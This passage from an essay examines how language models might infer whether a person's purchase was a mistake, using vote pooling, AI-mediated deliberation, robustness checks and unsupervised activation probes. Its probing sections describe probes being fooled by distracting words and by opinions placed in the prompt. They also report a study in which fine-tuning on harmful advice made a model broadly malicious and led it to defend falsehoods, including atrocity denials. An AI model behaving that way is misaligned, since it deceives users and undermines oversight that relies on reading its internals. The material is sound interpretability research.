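Giving every voter equal weight is still a choice of weights, and in the earlier example, counting mortgage advisers and debt advisers separately was enough to change the verdict on Dana's choice from sound to mistaken. Having a model list the voters doesn't help, since the list will reflect whatever the prompt made prominent. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that a crowd's wisdom depends on who is in it and how their judgements are elicited and combined. A forecaster can settle these matters by testing which crowd predicts best, but a developer can't test verdicts on Dana this way because no later event reveals whether she made a mistake.

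The weights could instead come from surveying a real population. A developer might show 1,000 randomly chosen adults Dana's story and find that 60% call the purchase a slip, with a margin of error of about three points. This is better than letting the prompt set the weights, because other researchers can repeat the survey and the result describes something outside the model. The survey has to question people rather than models, because models imitated national populations poorly in Khan and colleagues' tests.

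But the developer still has to choose the population. Suppose that 64% of people who rarely go to concerts call the purchase a slip, and 25% of regular concertgoers do. If regulars are a tenth of the country, the national figure is

0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 60%

Among Dana's friends, half of whom are regulars, it is about 45%. The national survey and the survey of her friends are equally factual but have opposite results. Someone has to decide whether the opinion of people in general or of people like Dana should count, and that is a normative assumption. This assumption is easier to discuss openly than the hidden weights in a prompt, because everyone can see who voted.

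Another proposal is to give votes to the people affected. If only Dana is affected, this amounts to letting her choose the interpreter, and the program still has to decide which of her choices counts. If she is buying the house with her sister, the sister also gets a vote, but she may vote "mistake" because she wants the house, whatever Dana wants. The encyclopedia describes a similar ambiguity in elections, where voters may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy people's preferences. Voting is a fair way for the sisters to decide what to do with joint savings, but a poor way to find out what Dana values.

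The proposal makes more sense for rules that cover many people. The users of a money program could vote on whether it should send reminders about expiring offers by default, and each could then opt out. Their vote would have authority because the rule applies to them, even if nobody claims that the result correctly identifies anyone's mistakes.

The choice of whose interpretations to pool makes no difference when every group gives the same verdict, as they would about Kasparov and Deep Blue. Pooling is safe in such cases, but a single competent interpreter would usually give the same answer. The choice matters most when the groups disagree, as they do about Dana.

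### Discussion instead of counting

Discussion might bring the groups together before anyone counts their answers. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether a language model can help people agree. It calls its system the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question. The model drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise it, and the model revises it. Tessler and colleagues trained the model on people's responses over several rounds to make its statements as popular as possible within each group.

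The experiments had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the discussion, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. The statements also gave prominence to dissenting views as well as the majority's, which a vote cannot do.

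The topics included Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage, climate change and childcare. They involve people's values, but participants had to consider what the country should do, not whether another person's action expressed that person's values or was a mistake. A group can agree to raise the minimum wage while its members hold different values, just as the adviser and the musician can agree that Dana should get a reminder. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can help people find a position they can all accept, but weak evidence that people can come to agree on an interpretation of someone.

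The training goal is another reason for caution. A statement such as "Dana cares about both the house and live music, and should take more time over large purchases" would probably please everyone without settling whether she made a mistake. It might be the best available advice, but a program that has to pay or refuse before midnight could not use it to decide.

Discussion can change what people regard as irrational. It did in Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, where the experimenters chose which side to argue for. A model that mediates discussion would have a similar influence through the drafts it writes, and all the groups that use it would get drafts from the same source. Discussion also makes people's evidence more alike. That may improve each person's judgement, but the judgements are no longer independent, so agreement among them no longer counts as independent confirmation.

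*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few empirical studies have examined how well language models support deliberation.

The same design could easily include a test of agreement on mistakes. Groups would discuss accounts like Dana's, then take a final vote on whether the person made a mistake as well as on what to do next. Some groups would contain mostly savers and others mostly concertgoers. If both kinds of group reached the same verdict, discussion would have made the verdict depend less on who was voting. If the savers' groups became surer that the person made a mistake and the concertgoers' groups became surer that she didn't, each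 group would be more united but the ambiguity would have grown.

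## What robustness checks and probes can show

Someone who distrusts majority votes can test each interpretation separately. If a model calls Dana's purchase a slip only because of the phrase "blew her money" in the prompt, rewording that phrase should change the verdict. An interpretation that stays the same through many such changes seems to depend on Dana and not on the prompt's wording. Scientists similarly trust a measurement more when a different instrument gives the same result.

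Based on this idea, a developer can reword the account of Dana's purchase, change details that shouldn't matter, ask the model to adopt a different persona, switch models, and use the interpretation to predict what she does next.

### Five checks on an interpretation

Rewording the question shows how noisy the model's answers are. Suppose the developer tries 20 wordings, and the model's probability of a slip averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average is 0.15/√20, or about 0.03, so one stray reply of 0.30 has little effect on the average. But the developer has to decide which wordings mean the same thing. "Dana spent $400 on a ticket" and "Dana blew $400 on a ticket" describe the same payment, but the second also implies that it was wasteful. If most of the 20 wordings contain such words, the average will be precise but biased.

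The developer can also change Dana's name, her city or the order in which the question lists the verdicts. If the model calls the purchase a slip when Dana makes it but not when Daniel does, it is responding to something that almost nobody thinks should matter. Other details are harder to classify. An adviser may regard the band as irrelevant because $400 is the same sum whoever is playing, while a musician would ask whether this was the band's last tour. Whether a verdict that changes with the band fails the check therefore depends on who decides which details are irrelevant.

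If the many-interpreters argument is right, contested verdicts will change when the developer changes the persona. The musician persona overturns "slip" and the adviser persona overturns "sound choice", so a developer who discards every verdict that a persona can overturn must discard both. Only the judgments that the personas share remain, such as that Dana wants a house at least a little and doesn't hate concerts. The check is good at finding which parts of a decomposition people dispute, but it can't settle the dispute.

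Switching models reveals quirks that come from one developer's data or training. If only the models built on Gemma explain the purchase by Dana's friendships, the explanation may reflect Gemma's quirks more than facts about Dana. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The last check is the strongest. Suppose that Dana sees three more ticket sales, none with a countdown clock, and buys nothing. A plain concert lover would buy at each sale with probability 0.8, and a saver who gives in to clocks with probability 0.1. The evidence then favours the saver by

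(0.9 / 0.2)³ ≈ 91 to 1

which is enough to discard the plain concert lover. It does nothing against a concert lover who also enjoys beating the clock, because that decomposition predicts the same behaviour as the saver's.

The predictions also have to depend on the decomposition. A language model given the sentence "Dana values saving but gives in to countdown clocks" will also use whatever else it learned about shoppers in training, and may predict her choices well even if the sentence is useless. The developer should therefore compare these predictions with the ones the model makes from Dana's history alone.

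All five checks miss a bias that every model and persona shares. Suppose models treat impulsive ticket-buying as a mistake because regretful buyers write more than contented ones. Rewording the account or renaming Dana won't remove this bias. A second model will have learned it from similar text, and the musician persona may have some of it too. Dana's later behaviour won't reveal it either, because the bias is about whether her impulse is a mistake, not when she acts on it.

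### Searching a model's activations for truth

All five checks examine what a model writes. A model might represent a better answer internally than the one it gives, so some researchers try to read that answer from the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a probability, for example that a statement is true.

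In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in a language model's activations that behaves like truth, without giving the probe any correct answers.

1. Write a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
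4. Train the probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss small:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test material. For the other five, the probe answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when they asked the models directly and adjusted for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%.

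The method also did well on versions of the checks above. Its accuracy varied less across different wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for asking the model directly. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so its accuracy may have fallen only because the prefix was unusual. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other tasks.

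This method has a sign ambiguity that resembles the case of the anti-rational Dana. A probe that gives true statements 0.1 and false ones 0.9 has the same loss as one that does the reverse, so training doesn't show which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels, presumably because such a statement is false if either half is. They leave questions without clear-cut answers to later work, and Dana's case raises such a question.

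### How a probe can find somebody's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a musician would approve, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. Every such feature therefore reaches the lowest possible loss. A second theorem shows that researchers can turn any probe into one for an arbitrary feature without changing a symmetrical version of the loss.

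The loss can rank Dana's interpreters by how certain they are, but not by how well they understand her. Asked whether she slipped, the musician gives probabilities of 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the adviser gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the counsellor gives 0.5 and 0.5. Their losses are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, so the musician ranks first and the counsellor last.

The theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to the test questions. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and put "Banana" or "Shed" at random at the end of each prompt. The accuracy of the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

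In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual tone. An instruction-trained model showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

In a third test, Alice gave no opinion on the question at hand. She had correctly answered earlier questions about the topics of short texts, except those about companies, which she always answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes with Burns and colleagues' method, varying only the random starting values. Almost half of these probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. Two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

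Similarly, a probe trained to find "what Dana really values" could end up detecting the adviser's view of her, particularly if the adviser's voice is prominent in the prompt. The probe's output would be confident and consistent, as the adviser's opinions are.

Burns argued that truth-like features are probably few enough that someone could list them and then pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities helps a model predict internet text. For values, the list would contain the interpreters. It would be useful, but it would not show which interpreter is correct.

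### Later attempts

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which weakens distracting features. It acknowledges that once the most prominent feature is weakened, the next most prominent may still not be knowledge.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a different method, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In one test, the correct label is the choice of a hypothetical person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but the model is asked only which of two poems is better. The method did no better than guessing. The researchers had designed the task to be impossible, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. But real people also have private tastes. If Dana buys expensive tickets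 to see a band because her late brother played her its records, such a method would probably return what people generally think of expensive tickets.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including some that train on easy labelled questions with the aim of generalising to hard ones. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This is worrying for anyone using such methods to judge people, because opinions in the prompt reduced accuracy much more than superficial changes to the text did.

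In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All of them except some combinations of probes tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematical solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. Ideally, the methods would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political claims, so the mathematics would account for most of the spread in scores. It accounted for less than 60% with every method, which means the methods were about as confident about politics as about mathematics, and they could be equally confident about Dana. Combining several probes only partly helped, and the researchers warn that nobody will notice a failure when there are no correct answers to check against.

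*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter model 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, and tested it on false statements that each figure would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible aether. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that 0 was the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones.

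| How the researchers changed the model | Rise in the probe's score for the relevant falsehoods | How often the model defended them when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Trained it more deeply to have the character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Trained it on harmful advice, which made it broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

The falsehoods in the last row included denials of historical atrocities. Prompting alone made the model adopt every persona convincingly but barely changed what the probe classified as true. A persona can therefore change what a model says without much changing how it represents the facts.

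If a model represents "Dana slipped" the way it represents facts about the aether, a probe might find the same verdict whether the model is playing the adviser or the musician. An experiment could train a probe on cases that people agree are slips, give the model each persona in turn, and check whether the probe's score for Dana stays the same while the model's stated verdict changes. A stable score would be evidence against the claim that a model contains only rival interpreters, but it could still reflect the outlook of the assistant persona or the most common opinion in the training text. The model has also read centuries of argument that ended with physicists abandoning the aether, but arguments about impulsive purchases have reached no comparable conclusion.

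Other work gives more reason for doubt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. General knowledge mostly stayed the same, while the information that changed concerned the topic of the conversation, which in Dana's case would be the purchase. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites a proposal by Ying and colleagues that models represent truth along several directions, some general and some specific to one subject. If so, a probe trained on geography might miss judgements about regret.

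Sturgeon and colleagues recommend using probes and behaviour together. Their probe's score for a statement helped to predict whether the model would defend it. The model defended low-scoring statements about 7% of the time and high-scoring ones 27% of the time. Their probes also needed labels, which are easy to get for geography. A probe for slips would need hundreds of purchases that someone had already labelled as slips or sound choices, and it would learn that person's way of sorting them.

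### Looking inside the person

A probe on a language model shows, at best, how the model represents Dana. Looking inside the person is a separate proposal, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker player also called Alice. She holds two kings, which make a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice decides to call, which ends the betting, and the better hand wins the money.

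She may want the money and think that the cards favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he will win. For this hand, one reward function is the exact negative of the other, and both lead her to call. Someone who knew the algorithm she uses to decide could tell which one she has.

| | Wants the money | Wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
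| Estimates P_win from | her cards and the table | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls when | P_win > 0.5 | P_win < 0.5 |

But this works only if the names in the algorithm mean what they seem to mean. Suppose the variable called P_win in the second column tracks Bob's chance of winning. The same algorithm then calls when Bob will probably lose, so Alice wants the money and thinks he is bluffing. Only the meaning of one label has changed, and a human brain has no written labels.

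Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowing what the agent does in every situation, which is what the observer in the impossibility theorem knows. White-box knowledge adds the agent's algorithm, as a diagram of unnamed parts. The third level adds the correct names for those parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and many sets of names fit the same algorithm.

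He thinks a preference for simplicity works well for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for naming the algorithm's parts. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" in the diagram, and the arrows would still make sense. Someone could also label two wires "beliefs" and "preferences" and call everything else the action selector. This labelling is simpler than a sensible division because it needs no boundaries inside the agent, and it amounts to the Dana who is indifferent to everything.

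A commenter replied with the example of ice hockey. When the teams switch ends for the second period, an account that separates what each team wants from how it plays has to change only which goal each team is attacking. The simplest description may therefore treat preferences separately. Armstrong answered that people may find this division simple because of how their minds model other minds, and that experiments would have to show whether other learners find it simple too.

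He suggests adding assumptions about what each name means, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If Dana has wanted a house for four years and the ticket for ten minutes, this assumption favours the house. But she may have loved the band since she was fifteen. The result then depends on whether the relevant desire is for this ticket or for this music, which is what the adviser and the musician dispute.

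Researchers who look inside language models also have difficulty naming what they find. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion of the film reviews.

### What an interpretation earns by passing

The checks still do useful work, as a list of candidate interpretations of Dana shows. The outcomes are invented.

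| Interpretation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| She slipped, since she "blew" her money | disappears when the developer rewords the account |
| She slipped, since women shop impulsively | disappears when Dana becomes Daniel |
| She bought the ticket to please her friends | appears in only one family of models |
| She loves concerts and would buy at any sale | fails when she ignores three ordinary sales |
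| She hates concerts and always defies her own wishes | predicts her behaviour, but gets almost no probability from any persona or model |
| She values saving and gives in to countdown clocks | survives |
| She loves concerts and enjoys beating the clock | survives |

The developer started with seven interpretations and now has two. Both predict that Dana will buy when she sees a clock, so a program can rely on that prediction whichever is right. They differ on whether the program should hide the clock from her. The developer can ask Dana or the public about that, which would have been much harder while the answer was still mixed with the effects of wording and stereotypes.

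Some grounds for discarding an interpretation are better than others, however. There is little reason to keep one that vanishes when the developer replaces a word with a synonym. But an interpretation that appears only with a particular persona may be a correct minority view, as abolitionism was among white Southerners in Cartwright's day, and a developer who kept only what most personas agreed on would discard it.
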